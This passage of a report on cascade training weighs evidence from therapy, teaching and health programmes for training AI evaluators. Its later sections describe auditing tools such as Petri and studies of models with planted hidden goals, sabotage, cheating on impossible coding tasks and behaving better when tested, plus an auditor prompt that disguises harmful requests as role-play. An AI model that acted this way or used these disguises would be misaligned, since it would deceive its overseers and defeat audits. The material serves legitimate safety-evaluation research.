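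More than 7,500 participants there took a test before and after the last stage of training, and their knowledge improved significantly. They did better on lesson planning than on assessing pupils' progress. So people can learn at the third tier of a national cascade. The organisers did not report how the master trainers scored on the same test.

Trainees may also learn the material but not use it. In *Cascading training down into the classroom*, Wedell (2005) studied data from 511 teachers in a cascade for teaching English to young children and concluded that training alone did not guarantee that they would apply it in class. Wedell recommended planning for the classroom alongside the training. For AI evaluators, that could mean arranging before the course begins for graduates to have access to models and enough time to read logs.

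Hayes's defence also has a weakness, because if every failed cascade counts as badly run, no result could count against the method. His criteria are more useful for forecasting. Planners could state beforehand which criteria a programme meets, then see whether programmes that meet more of them lose less skill.

Hayes's criterion that expertise be spread as widely as possible will be especially hard to meet in AI evaluation. Governments would turn to a cascade because so few people have that expertise. The early tiers will have to depend on a handful of experts, and how much skill is lost will depend largely on whether those experts keep checking the work of people they did not teach themselves.

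## The case that a supervised cascade can keep its standard

Norway has trained family therapists through a cascade since 1999, and it scores recordings of their work before certifying them. The latest group measured scored slightly higher on average than the group the American developers taught in person. The Norwegian record of skill appears to be the longest from any cascade, and it is the best evidence that a central team can stop quality from falling as training spreads.

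The programme, GenerationPMTO, helps parents of children with behaviour problems. Until 2017 it was called Parent Management Training – Oregon Model (PMTO). In Norway it serves families with a child aged 3 to 12. The therapist shows parents how to encourage good behaviour, set limits and solve problems, and rehearses these skills with them in role play, typically over 25 one-hour sessions. A manual sets out the method, but the therapist must judge when to follow the plan and when to deal with something the family brings up. Red-teaming involves a similar mix of procedure and judgement.

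### How full transfer works

*Scaling up an Empirically Supported Intervention with Long-Term Outcomes* (Askeland, Forgatch and colleagues, 2019) describes Norway's approach as "full transfer". The developers train a first generation of trainees, then gradually hand control of the programme to a national organisation. The best of the first generation train, coach and score everyone who follows.

In Norway, the developers' team trained 40 people, and 34 of them qualified in 2001. A manager at the national centre for the programme chose ten of the most qualified to form a national team. This team took over the training and coaching, and the developers trained the leaders of its scoring group in 2003. The team has since picked the most competent people from each generation to help train the next. It now has 20 members, and about 60 other therapists work under them as trainers and coaches.

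The developers still set an annual test for the scorers, but the Norwegians decide who qualifies. *Implementing an Evidence-Based Intervention for Children in Europe* (Sigmarsdóttir, Forgatch and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a similar method, the Cascading Implementation Model, in which the original organisation keeps control of certification. Full transfer saves money in the long run, because the country no longer pays foreign experts to supervise, but it leaves the national team to judge the results of its own teaching. An AI safety institute that helped another country train evaluators would have to choose between handing over certification and keeping control of it.

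### The training course

The course lasts 18 months. Trainees attend 21 days of workshops and have a day of group coaching about every two weeks. They film their sessions with families, and the coaches work from the videos, so a coach can see mistakes the trainee didn't notice. Each trainee must take at least five families through the whole programme.

Employers agree in writing to let trainees spend at least 40% of their working time over 18 months on the training and on these families, which comes to about seven months of full-time work. Nepal's course for teachers, by comparison, lasted 15 days. The Norwegian figure somewhat overstates the time the training adds, because the trainees were treating families who needed help anyway.

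To qualify, a trainee submits recordings of four sessions. Two cover encouragement and two cover discipline, and in each pair one session introduces the skill and the other deals with problems in using it. Scorers, who are themselves certified therapists and never mark people from their own region, rate each recording from 1 to 9 in five categories:

- knowledge of the method
- the structure of the session
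- teaching
- process skills, such as making the family feel safe and supported
- overall development, which includes the parents' progress and apparent satisfaction

A score of 4 to 6 is acceptable and 7 to 9 is good. Trainees need an average of at least 6.0 to qualify. Anyone whose recording fails gets written feedback and extra coaching, and has three chances to resubmit. After qualifying, therapists have 16 more days of group coaching over two years, then at least three days a year.

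An AI institute could copy most of this. Trainees could record their screens while they read logs or attack a model, and each could complete five real evaluations under a coach. The scoring would be harder to copy. A scorer can see on video whether a therapist used role play, but when an evaluator reports no problems, the scorer can't tell from the recording alone whether there were any to find. The institute would need to plant faults in some of the logs.

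### Scores across seven generations

Askeland and colleagues report the following results.

| Generation | Year qualified | Qualified / started | Average score | SD | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2001 | 34 / 40 | 6.94 | 1.04 | 9 |
| 2 | 2003 | 79 / 82 | 6.34 | 0.71 | 29 |
| 3 | 2006 | 69 / 69 | 6.95 | 0.62 | 39 |
| 4 | 2009 | 111 / 121 | 6.89 | 0.56 | 67 |
| 5 | 2011 | 73 / 82 | 6.80 | 0.40 | 54 |
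| 6 | 2015 | 90 / 92 | 6.93 | 0.43 | 81 |
| 7 | 2017 | 35 / 35 | 7.03 | 0.41 | 35 |

Of the 521 people who started the course, 491 (94%) qualified, and 314 of those (64%) were still practising with a valid certificate. The 64% includes people who had qualified one year earlier and others who had qualified 17 years earlier, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical therapist stays.

The average fell by 0.6 points in the second generation, the first that Norwegians trained. Askeland and colleagues call the drop small, but it is roughly 0.7 within-group standard deviations. Scores recovered in the third generation, and no later generation has averaged below 6.8. Researchers who studied the first three generations had expected scores to keep falling because they assumed that local trainers would not match the developers.

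The standard held even though the trainees became less specialised. In the first generation, 53% belonged to the more highly educated group, most of whom had at least six years of university and advanced training in psychology or psychiatry. In the six later generations, about 13% did, and most trainees had a three-year degree in a field such as social work, teaching or nursing. Lower education probably didn't cause the dip, since the third generation had even fewer highly educated trainees than the second. This is encouraging for AI institutes, which will run out of experienced researchers to recruit long before they have enough evaluators.

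The spread of scores also narrowed, from 1.04 to 0.41. If the scores are accurate, it now matters less which therapist a family gets.

### The same dip in three other countries

Sigmarsdóttir and colleagues followed 300 trainees in Iceland, Denmark and the Netherlands, 255 of whom qualified. They used the same scoring system and pass mark.

| Country | Qualified | First generation | Second generation | Latest generation |
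|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 52 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (sixth) |
| Denmark | 108 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.1 (eighth) |
| Netherlands | 95 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.4 (fourth) |

Scores dropped in the second generation in all three countries. Only the Dutch drop was statistically significant, but the first generation had just two qualified therapists in Iceland and four in Denmark, so the averages there are unreliable. Scores recovered by the third generation in Iceland and the Netherlands. In Denmark, they stayed at 6.9 until the fifth, which averaged 7.2.

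A dip in all four countries suggests a common cause. The local trainers may have needed practice, as they were teaching the course for the first time while also translating materials and setting up an organisation. Selection may also have contributed, because organisers chose the first generation partly for their ability to lead later ones. If inexperience is the main cause, an AI institute should expect its first home-grown trainers to do worse than the experts, and should watch their classes closely.

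Denmark is also a better test of extra tiers than Norway. Norwegians trained the first Danish therapists, so those therapists were in tier 2 or below, and the people Danes later trained on their own were in tier 3 or below. Those later trainees scored about as well as their counterparts in Iceland and the Netherlands, which is hard to explain if every tier loses a substantial share of the skill. But they had outside help, since Norwegians gave some coaching to the third and fourth generations and the developers became involved from the fifth.

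### Results for families

Higher scores matter only if they reflect better help for families. Economists who estimate the value of parenting programmes often assume a "scale-up penalty" of 25% to 50%, meaning that the benefits shrink by that much when a programme moves from a small trial to a whole country.

*Is There a Scale-up Penalty?* (Tommeraas and Ogden, 2015) compared 59 families from an early trial in Norway, mostly treated by first-generation therapists, with 263 families from the national roll-out, mostly treated by second- and third-generation therapists. Parents and teachers rated the children's behaviour before and after treatment. Improvement did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers suggested a scale-up penalty of 0%.

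The parents' ratings support that conclusion. Their average score for problems such as aggression and defiance fell by 7.1 points in both groups. The teachers' ratings are less reassuring, because the same score fell by 6.6 points in the early group but only 1.3 in the roll-out. The early group had worse problems to begin with, which left more room for improvement, and both groups ended up at about 19 points. After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the difference between the groups across all the teachers' ratings was not significant. But they had teachers' ratings after treatment for only 48 children in the early group, so they could easily have missed a moderately worse result in the roll-out.

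About a third of the roll-out families also dropped out of the study, compared with 7% of the early group. If families who were doing badly were more likely to leave, the roll-out would look better than it was. Tommeraas and Ogden didn't assign families to the two groups at random, either. Their results make a very large penalty on the parents' measures unlikely, but don't show that there was none.

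In a direct comparison of the generations, families did slightly better with second- and third-generation therapists than with the first, but the differences were not significant. This is odd because the second generation had scored clearly lower. Either its therapists were better than their scores suggested, or a gap of 0.6 points makes little difference to families.

Dutch evidence suggests that the scores matter, but only modestly. Thijssen, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Fidelity during Therapist Initial Training is related to Subsequent Effectiveness*, compared the certification scores of 25 therapists with the later progress of 86 families. Higher scores went with a larger fall in parents' stress after 18 months (a correlation of 0.32), but had almost no relationship with parents' daily reports of bad behaviour. Therapists' scores averaged 7.20 for families who completed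 the treatment and 6.65 for families who dropped out. Both averages are above the pass mark, which Thijssen and colleagues recommend raising.

Fixsen (2025) argues in *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation* that a good measure of fidelity should correlate with results at 0.70 or higher. The Dutch correlations fall far short, although they would probably have been higher if the study had included therapists who failed. Fixsen's standard is also demanding, since the two examples given for other therapies reach only 0.30 and 0.61. An AI institute could likewise check whether evaluators with high marks later find more real faults.

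Even perfect fidelity doesn't make a method useful. *The Effectiveness of Parent Management Training—Oregon Model in Clinically Referred Children* reports a Dutch trial in which the programme did no better than usual care. In Norway's own trial, the programme's advantage in children's behaviour was no longer significant a year after treatment. A cascade could likewise faithfully teach a red-teaming protocol to hundreds of people who then find nothing that companies' ordinary tests would have missed.

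### Other explanations for the steady scores

Therapists must score at least 6.0 to qualify, so the average for qualified therapists can't fall much below that, however bad the training gets. Worse training should instead produce more failures, but of the 502 trainees who submitted recordings, only 11 never passed.

But 75 trainees had failing sessions and were allowed to try again. The published averages come from 1,964 recordings, exactly four for each qualified therapist, so they probably exclude the failed attempts. A weaker later generation might have needed more attempts and still ended up with the same average. Askeland and colleagues don't break down the resubmissions by generation.

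Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. Someone with a 50% chance of passing on each attempt would have a 94% chance of passing at least once in four. But trainees got extra coaching between attempts, and many presumably improved. A planner may care more about whether trainees eventually reach the standard than about how many attempts they need.

The second generation's average of 6.34 with an SD of 0.71 would also be strange if nobody had scored below 6.0, because nearly everyone would have to be just above the pass mark and a few people far above it. The figures for the first two generations come from an earlier study, which may have included some lower scores. In that case, part of the recovery would come from a change in which scores the researchers counted.

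The scorers changed as well. Norwegians took over most of the certification scoring with the second generation, just when the average fell. They may have been stricter than the developers, which would also explain why second-generation therapists got good results with families despite their lower scores. In Iceland and the Netherlands, new scorers were in training while the averages recovered, and Denmark's recovery followed the certification of a new scoring team. Sigmarsdóttir and colleagues think this training may have helped raise the scores. It could have done so by improving the coaching or by making the scoring more generous. The developers' annual test makes a large shift in scoring less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

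Norway is also weaker evidence about long cascades than its seven generations make it appear. The national team had the same members for its first ten years, and it has led the training of every generation since the first. Someone who learned from a founding member in 2017 is in tier 2, just like someone who qualified in 2003. Other trainees learned from people in later generations and are in lower tiers, but the published scores don't separate them from the tier 2 trainees. In Sadki's formula, quality falls with each tier, not each year, so the formula would also predict steady scores if most of the later trainees were in tier 2.

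The most useful lesson from Norway for a planner may be that a country can train several hundred people without a long chain if it keeps a stable group of good trainers and has them teach one class after another. The drawback is slow growth. Norway added 457 therapists in the 16 years after the first generation qualified.

All of these scores come from certification, when trainees knew that someone would mark their work. Tommeraas and Ogden say therapists had to submit between two and eight recordings a year to stay certified, which should have discouraged drift. But Askeland and colleagues report no scores from those later recordings, and say that assessing therapists after certification is hard to afford without research funding. The steady averages therefore show that each generation could meet the standard once, at certification.

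It is also unclear which part of the programme kept the scores up, because nobody ran a similar Norwegian cascade without the video coaching. Recruitment may have helped. Some members of the first generation refused to follow the quality checks or accept their assigned coach, and the national team became more selective afterwards. Trainees were volunteers, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Expanding Programs Internationally* (2014), and their managers promised them time to use the method after the course. The Norwegian centre also had a fixed place in the national budget. Money can't fully explain the scores, though, because the organisations in Iceland, Denmark and the Netherlands had limited resources and their scores recovered too.

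Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the programme. Marion Forgatch, one of its founders, co-wrote both the Norwegian and the three-country studies. Her co-authors on the Norwegian study work at the national centre that runs the programme, as do Tommeraas and Ogden. To their credit, they published the dip. An outside team could check their results by mixing old recordings from all seven generations, removing the dates, and having new scorers mark them. The mix should include the failed recordings, if they still exist.

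## The case for coaching, joint work and software

A sceptic of cascades could credit Norway's steady scores to the video coaching and doubt that tiers of trainers are needed. On this view, new AI evaluators should learn by working beside experts on real audits. Another way to avoid tiers is to build the experts' skill into protocols and software, so that newcomers have less to learn.

### Learning on joint audits

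Brundage and colleagues want people to learn partly on the job. They expect organisations with different skills to work together on audits for some years. For example, a large accounting firm might bring in specialists in AI evaluation and cybersecurity. One lead auditor would coordinate the team and take responsibility for the whole audit.

People without accreditation could join in limited roles such as technical analysis. A newcomer might read agent logs for two weeks while an expert rereads a sample and explains what the newcomer missed. The paper suggests recruiting from universities, because many graduate students, postdocs and professors already have the technical skills and would benefit from the income and experience. Academics may also be more independent, since many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that need auditing.

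Brundage and colleagues also call for formal training and tiered certificates, so their proposal would add joint work to a training system rather than replace courses with it.

They also warn that shared audits can blur responsibility and make quality uneven. A lead auditor could even serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Secrecy could be a bigger problem for trainees. They suggest protecting confidential material by showing some of it only to part of the team, on the company's premises. Trainees outside that group would miss the evidence that is hardest to study elsewhere.

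### Coaching and central training in South Africa

The best tests of learning beside an expert come from schools and health services. *How to Improve Teaching Practice?* (Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in 180 South African primary schools. Teachers in 50 schools went to two-day courses at a central venue twice a year. A specialist coach visited another 50 schools about once a month to watch a lesson, give feedback and demonstrate techniques. The other 80 schools had neither.

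Teachers in both programmes received the same daily lesson plans and reading booklets. The coaches also taught on the central courses, so the difference in results can't be due to better instructors.

| | Central training | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per teacher in a year | 34 hours | 37 hours |
| Gain in pupils' reading after two years | 0.12 SD | 0.24 SD |
| Yearly cost per pupil | $31 | $43 |
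| Gain per $100 spent per pupil per year | 0.39 SD | 0.57 SD |

Coaching almost certainly helped. The gain from central training could be luck, because a programme with no effect would produce a result that large about one time in six. It is less certain that coaching beat central training. The two groups had gained almost equally after the first year, and the gap opened in the second, when the pupils moved to different teachers. Chance alone would produce such a gap in second-year progress about one time in ten.

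Coaching seemed to matter most for a difficult technique in which the teacher listens to small groups of children read aloud. In observed lessons, coaching raised the number of pupils reading from the booklets by 4.6, compared with 1.6 for central training. But the two programmes improved observed lessons by nearly the same amount on a broader index of small-group reading. Neither changed how often the whole class read aloud together, which almost all teachers already had their classes do.

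This suggests teaching AI evaluators to run a standard test in a short course and saving coaches for harder work, such as deciding whether an odd log shows cheating. The course would still need good materials. Every trained or coached teacher had detailed lesson plans, so the trial doesn't show how well coaching works without them.

### Supervised practice in Sweden

Motivational interviewing is a way of talking to people about habits such as smoking so that they find their own reasons to change. The practitioner has to listen to each answer and decide what to say next, much as a red-teamer does with a chatbot. In *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 174 nurses, physiotherapists, social workers and others to a workshop, either alone or followed by six sessions of telephone supervision, one a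 month.

Before each session, the trainee recorded a 20-minute conversation with an actor playing a patient. A supervisor scored the recording, then spent half an hour discussing the scores and rehearsing one or two skills with the trainee.

Six months after the workshop, the supervised group did better on six of seven measures. In that group, 61% reached "beginning proficiency" on the overall rating of their conversations, compared with 40% of the others. But on two of the five standards, fewer than half of the supervised group reached that level, and Beckman and colleagues conclude that neither form of training was enough for most participants.

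Even this modest benefit may be overstated. The supervised group recorded five extra conversations, so they had more practice as well as more feedback. They had also spent months discussing their results on the same scoring system the trial used to compare the groups. The supervisors did the final scoring, and they knew who had received supervision.

Beckman and colleagues call the supervision costly. Each trainee needed three hours of a supervisor's time on the telephone, plus the time to score six recordings. Only 15% of the 1,165 practitioners invited to the trial joined, and those who refused or dropped out most often cited lack of time. Joint audits might avoid this lack of time, because trainees would learn during work they were already paid to do.

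Beckman and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies. At least three-quarters of clinicians reached beginning proficiency in the general spirit of the method in only two of them, and both of those studies continued training and supervision until the clinicians were competent. An AI institute could do the same by fixing the standard and letting the number of coached audits vary by trainee.

### Whether coaching uses up the experts

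An expert who spends the day coaching has less time to evaluate models. In South Africa, coaching cost only $12 more per pupil than central training, but this difference is a misleading measure of the expert time coaching takes. Central training was expensive mainly because of the venue and the teachers' travel, food and lodging, which together cost almost as much as a year's salary for all three coaches.

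Coaching compares less well when measured in expert time. Ten instructors each taught on the central courses for about eight days a year, for a total of 80 days, and trainers made 157 follow-up visits to schools. Three coaches working 200 days each would use 600 days, about two and a half times as much expert time, even if every follow-up visit took a full day. Expert time is the more important measure for AI evaluation because experts are hard to find.

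Joint audits reduce the expert time needed for training, because the expert would be doing the audit anyway. The expert spends extra time only on explaining and checking, and trainees can make up for some of that by taking over routine work. Whether they make up for all of it depends on how quickly they learn and how long they stay.

Another answer is that coaches needn't be leading experts. The 12 Swedish supervisors had 120 hours of initial training in scoring conversations and practised scoring together every week. In South Africa, the company that ran the programme gave the coaches extra training at the start of each term. However, if experts train the coaches and the coaches train everyone else, the result is a two-tier cascade. Coaching can replace lectures within a tier, but it doesn't remove the need for tiers once there are more trainees than the experts can coach themselves.

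### A tablet course in Malawi

Recorded lessons should be less vulnerable to dilution, because they present the same material every time, while a trainer may forget some of it or skip a section when time is short. *Digital Training for Lay Health Care Workers' Knowledge and Skills* (Tembo, 2026) reports a trial of tablet-guided training at 34 health facilities in Malawi. The 306 participants were health workers without professional qualifications who counsel people with HIV about getting their partners and children tested.

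All the workers had received a two-hour lesson in 2021 and regular mentoring visits. In 2022, 125 of them also took the tablet programme. Assessors who didn't know which workers had taken it then listened to two role-played counselling sessions and scored them against a 15-item checklist.

When people played patients with HIV, the tablet group scored 65.9% and the other group scored 35.4%. When people played partners or relatives, the scores were 72.0% and 48.0%. Knowledge improved by only about four percentage points more in the tablet group, so a written exam would have missed most of the benefit.

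The trial is weak evidence that software can replace teachers, because the tablet group got much more training, about 35 hours on top of the original two. This included eight hours of video lessons, nearly 14 hours of face-to-face practice in small groups, an hour of feedback by telephone, and six two-hour meetings about the facility's results. Five of the researchers helped run the training. Tembo thinks that demonstration, practice and feedback probably did more than the facts in the lessons.

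The explanations did come from the tablet, and everyone finished the videos within three weeks. An AI institute could film an expert reading an agent's log and reserve its live sessions for practice. Trainees at every tier would then get the same explanation, but someone would still have to correct their work.

### How automated auditing tools work

In AI evaluation, software can also do some of the job itself. Anthropic says that models now have too many possible behaviours for researchers to test by hand. Its open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, uses one AI model to test another.

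A person writes a short instruction about a behaviour to look for. An "auditor" model turns the instruction into a scenario, in which it plays the user and makes up the files and tool results that the tested model sees. The conversation can run for dozens of turns. A "judge" model then scores the transcript. Hundreds of these conversations can run at once, and a person can read the worst-scoring transcripts first.

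*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an example of such an instruction. The auditor is told to invent a new disguise for a harmful request, such as a role-play or a false claim of authority, to test whether the model will help. The judge gives 1 for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete help. A newcomer can reuse the instruction and the scoring guide without being able to write either.

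Anthropic's *Petri* reports that 111 of these instructions drew a wide range of bad behaviour from 14 leading models, including deception and attempts to undermine human oversight. This shows that the tool can find problems, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

### What the tools find and miss

To measure how often a tool misses faults, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether the tool finds it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes tests of three agents in 2025. One investigated a model with a secret goal, which Anthropic had earlier given to teams of human researchers as a test. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and the system combined their findings. Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

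Another agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. When the agent used ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. A tool that produced many varied prompts raised this to 58.0%. When the agent was given Petri's transcripts and summaries, the rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than with ordinary chat.

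Petri still helped with some behaviours. With Petri, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 attempts that a model deferred too much to users, compared with 17 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues blame the weaker overall result on Petri's standard instructions, which mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage.

They also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent that used it. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and at other times it couldn't separate the evidence from the noise or work out what the evidence meant. A poorly trained person could fail in the same ways, so a better tool doesn't remove the need for a skilled user. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and newer models would probably do better.

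The clearest comparison between a tool and a person comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. The tool, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

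The tool had usually scored the individual acts of sabotage correctly. The evidence disappeared when the system averaged thousands of transcripts, because the harmless models also behaved oddly at times. Treutlein and colleagues say that the tool would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. The sabotaging models were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide.

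This is good evidence that software can multiply an expert's work, since one person could hardly have produced and read 2,100 transcripts in two hours. It is little evidence about newcomers, because Bowman is among the most experienced people in the field. Shenoy and colleagues tested 25 auditors of varying experience on a related task, but those auditors struggled. A useful next experiment would be to give Petri's transcripts to people who had just finished a course.

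Newcomers would also have to set the tool up, and the set-up can change the result as much as the choice of model does. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. They scored cheating from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores from 20 conversations for each set-up. All four rows below are for Grok 4.5.

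| Auditor model | Extra material for the auditor | Average cheating score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | A real software project | 1.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | Records of the tested model on a similar test | 9.1 |

The records may not have mattered much. A short summary of the similar test produced most of the increase without the records, and the increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the behaviour in different words.

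An auditor model is supposed to provoke bad behaviour, so a low score may only mean that the auditor didn't use the right approach. Someone who saw only the 1.3 might approve a model that cheats readily in other circumstances. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study. This is sensible, but whoever runs the study still has to decide how to interpret disagreements between the auditors.

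### Who checks the tool

A gap in a popular tool affects more people than a trainer forgetting part of the method, because it reaches everyone who relies on the tool rather than one class. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it too. If both relied on the same instructions, the government's tests could miss the same problems as the developer's. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit. The handover makes the tool more independent of Anthropic but doesn't show how much the tool misses.

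AI judges can't settle the matter alone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so it could have missed the same kind of harm in both roles. Slater and colleagues used three different judges, which agreed only moderately about behaviour. The study had no human scores to compare them with, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate.

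Models with planted faults, such as those Sheshadri and colleagues have published, are a better check. Because the faults are known, a person with little experience could measure how many a tool finds. Checking a tool can also take less expert time than checking a cascade, because one good team can test the tool for all its users, whereas an institute with 36 trainers has to observe all 36.

Experts would have to keep making new test models, though, and Anthropic acknowledges that planted faults may not resemble those that arise naturally. Tools also need updating because models may notice that they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations more realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from transcripts of real coding sessions, because an auditor that invents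 the whole scenario can contradict itself or reveal that it is a test.

Relying on software could also make future experts harder to train. Bowman caught two of the saboteurs by reading transcripts that were left out of the summary, and trainees who see only summaries won't learn to do that. They may also trust the software too much, as many of Park and colleagues' red-teamers did. An institute could have trainees read transcripts from models with planted faults and write down their own verdicts before they see the tool's.

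## What happens when recent trainees teach instead of experts

An institute that needs more evaluators than its experts can coach will have to let recent trainees do some of the teaching. Two randomised trials of talking therapies compared the skills of people taught by experts with those of people taught by recent trainees, and neither found a lasting advantage for the expert-taught group. Comparisons without random assignment are less consistent, and one found a large loss of skill when recent trainees did the teaching.

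### The college counselling trial

Between 2012 and 2017, therapists at 24 US college counselling centres learned interpersonal psychotherapy, a treatment for depression and eating disorders that focuses on the patient's relationships. *Training Models for Implementing Evidence-Based Psychological Treatment* (Wilfley, Agras and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of randomly assigning each centre to one of two kinds of training.

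At 12 centres, an expert taught the therapists in a two-day workshop and offered them an hour-long call every month for up to a year. At each of the other 12, the expert trained only one therapist, who then taught the rest. This in-house trainer attended the same workshop, treated up to two patients with feedback from the expert, and went to a second workshop on how to teach. Teaching the colleagues took about six months. The expert's own students were in tier 1 and the in-house trainers' colleagues were in tier 2, so the trial measures the effect of one extra step.

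The centres recruited 184 therapists, and the analysis covers the 115 who recorded their sessions and stayed in the study. Six raters scored the recordings for adherence and competence without knowing which training each therapist had received. Raghavan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues later calculated what the training had cost the centres in *Cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer versus expert consultation training models* (2024).

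| | Expert taught everyone | In-house trainer taught colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence before and after (0 to 1) | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.03 → 0.27 |
| Competence before and after (0 to 2) | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Average cost per therapist | $2,055 | $3,407 |

Competence rose by 0.073 points more in the in-house group than among the expert's students. That is about 0.47 SD, which puts the average in-house trainee above roughly 68% of the expert's students. The difference in adherence was small enough that it could be due to chance. Raghavan and colleagues also report a figure of 1.16 SD for competence, but this is the in-house group's improvement over its own starting point, not its advantage over the expert's students.

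The result doesn't show that recent trainees teach better than experts, because the in-house group may have had more support. The in-house trainers offered a group meeting every week, while the expert offered a call once a month. Therapists in the two groups reported using similar amounts of consultation, about nine hours in-house and 12 with the expert, but such reports are unreliable. The expert's students reported an average of 10.4 hours of training and consultation with the expert, whose own log showed 4.3. Nobody could check the in-house hours this way. The raters also scored the sessions before the expert's year of calls had ended, so the expert's students may not yet have had all their support.

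A bigger problem is how little skill either group gained. The in-house trainees averaged 0.21 on a competence scale that runs to 2. The scale may partly explain the low scores, if no single session lets a therapist show every skill on it. Still, the expert's students reached only 0.13, so there was little skill for an extra tier to lose. At an AI institute whose experts taught badly, tier 2 could likewise match tier 1 because nobody in either tier could read an agent's log.

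Adherence rose further up its scale, so it is a better test of whether the extra tier of training weakens results. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 points worse to 0.10 points better for the in-house group than for the expert's students. Since the expert's students gained 0.19 points, the extra tier is unlikely to have reduced the gain by more than about a tenth, at least when trainers meet their trainees every week.

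### What the in-house trainers cost

In-house training cost $1,352 more per therapist than expert training, mainly because preparing each trainer cost an average of $8,194 and a trainer taught only about five people in the study. Once the trainer was ready, teaching a colleague cost $1,821, which was $234 less than having the expert do it. A trainer would have to teach 35 people before in-house training became cheaper.

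Bigger classes would lower the cost per person. At eight centres, the trainers also taught 46 colleagues who were not in the study, which cut the cost per person there to $894, excluding the trainer's own preparation. At that rate, a trainer could recover the $8,194 after teaching about seven people. However, bigger classes would also make an expert's workshop cheaper per person, and nobody tested the 46 extra trainees.

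Raghavan and colleagues conclude that in-house training is better value because a one-point gain in competence cost $353 less, at $19,033 against $19,386 with the expert. That difference is less than 2%, and the average in-house trainee gained less than a fifth of a point. The same calculation for adherence favours the expert, at $10,816 per point against $14,813 in-house, so cost is a weak argument for either method.

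An AI institute would also risk losing its investment if the trainer left. Raghavan and colleagues suggest having the first trainer prepare others as a precaution. Those replacements would learn to teach from the first trainer rather than the expert, which this trial did not test.

### Equal supervision in Connecticut

A smaller trial makes a fairer comparison because both groups had the same supervision schedule. *Teaching community program clinicians motivational interviewing using expert and train-the-trainer strategies* (Martino, Ball and colleagues, 2011) reports on 92 clinicians at 12 addiction and mental health programmes in Connecticut. The training covered motivational interviewing, the method Swedish practitioners learned by telephone in the trial by Beckman and colleagues.

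Martino and colleagues randomly assigned each programme to an expert, an in-house trainer or self-study with the training materials. The experts and in-house trainers each gave a workshop and then held three monthly supervision sessions, where they coached clinicians using ratings of their work. The in-house trainers had to be certified in the method before they learned to teach it.

Clinicians in both taught groups improved more than those who studied alone, and more of them reached the standard that researchers require in clinical trials. The two taught groups differed little from each other. Herschell and colleagues add that the experts' students gained more at first in role-played sessions, but that this advantage had disappeared at follow-up 12 weeks later. There were few differences in sessions with real clients.

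The gap could have closed because the in-house group caught up or because the experts' students lost some of what they had learned. Only catching up would show that supervision had made up for the weaker start. The trial was also small, with 12 programmes divided among three kinds of training, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

These two trials are more encouraging than the early studies that found a "watering down" from supervisors to staff. This is partly because Wilfley and Martino compared two sets of students, while the early studies compared people with their teachers.

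### Trials that follow the clients

Neither trial's comparison of fidelity can show whether clients did better. Herschell and colleagues designed a Pennsylvania trial to measure both clinicians' skills and clients' progress. They assigned 50 clinics, county by county, to one of three ways of learning parent–child interaction therapy, in which a therapist coaches parents while they are with their child.

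In the cascade, an expert trains a clinician who then repeats the training for colleagues. In a "learning collaborative", clinicians, supervisors and senior managers from several organisations take part together. In distance education, clinicians work through the material by themselves. All three include consultation with a trainer. The 2015 protocol calls for testing the clinicians over two years and collecting reports from parents for a year after treatment begins.

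A health department can use this design to learn which package works best, but not to isolate the effect of an extra tier. If the collaborative did better than the cascade, that might be because managers took part, not because the teachers were more expert.

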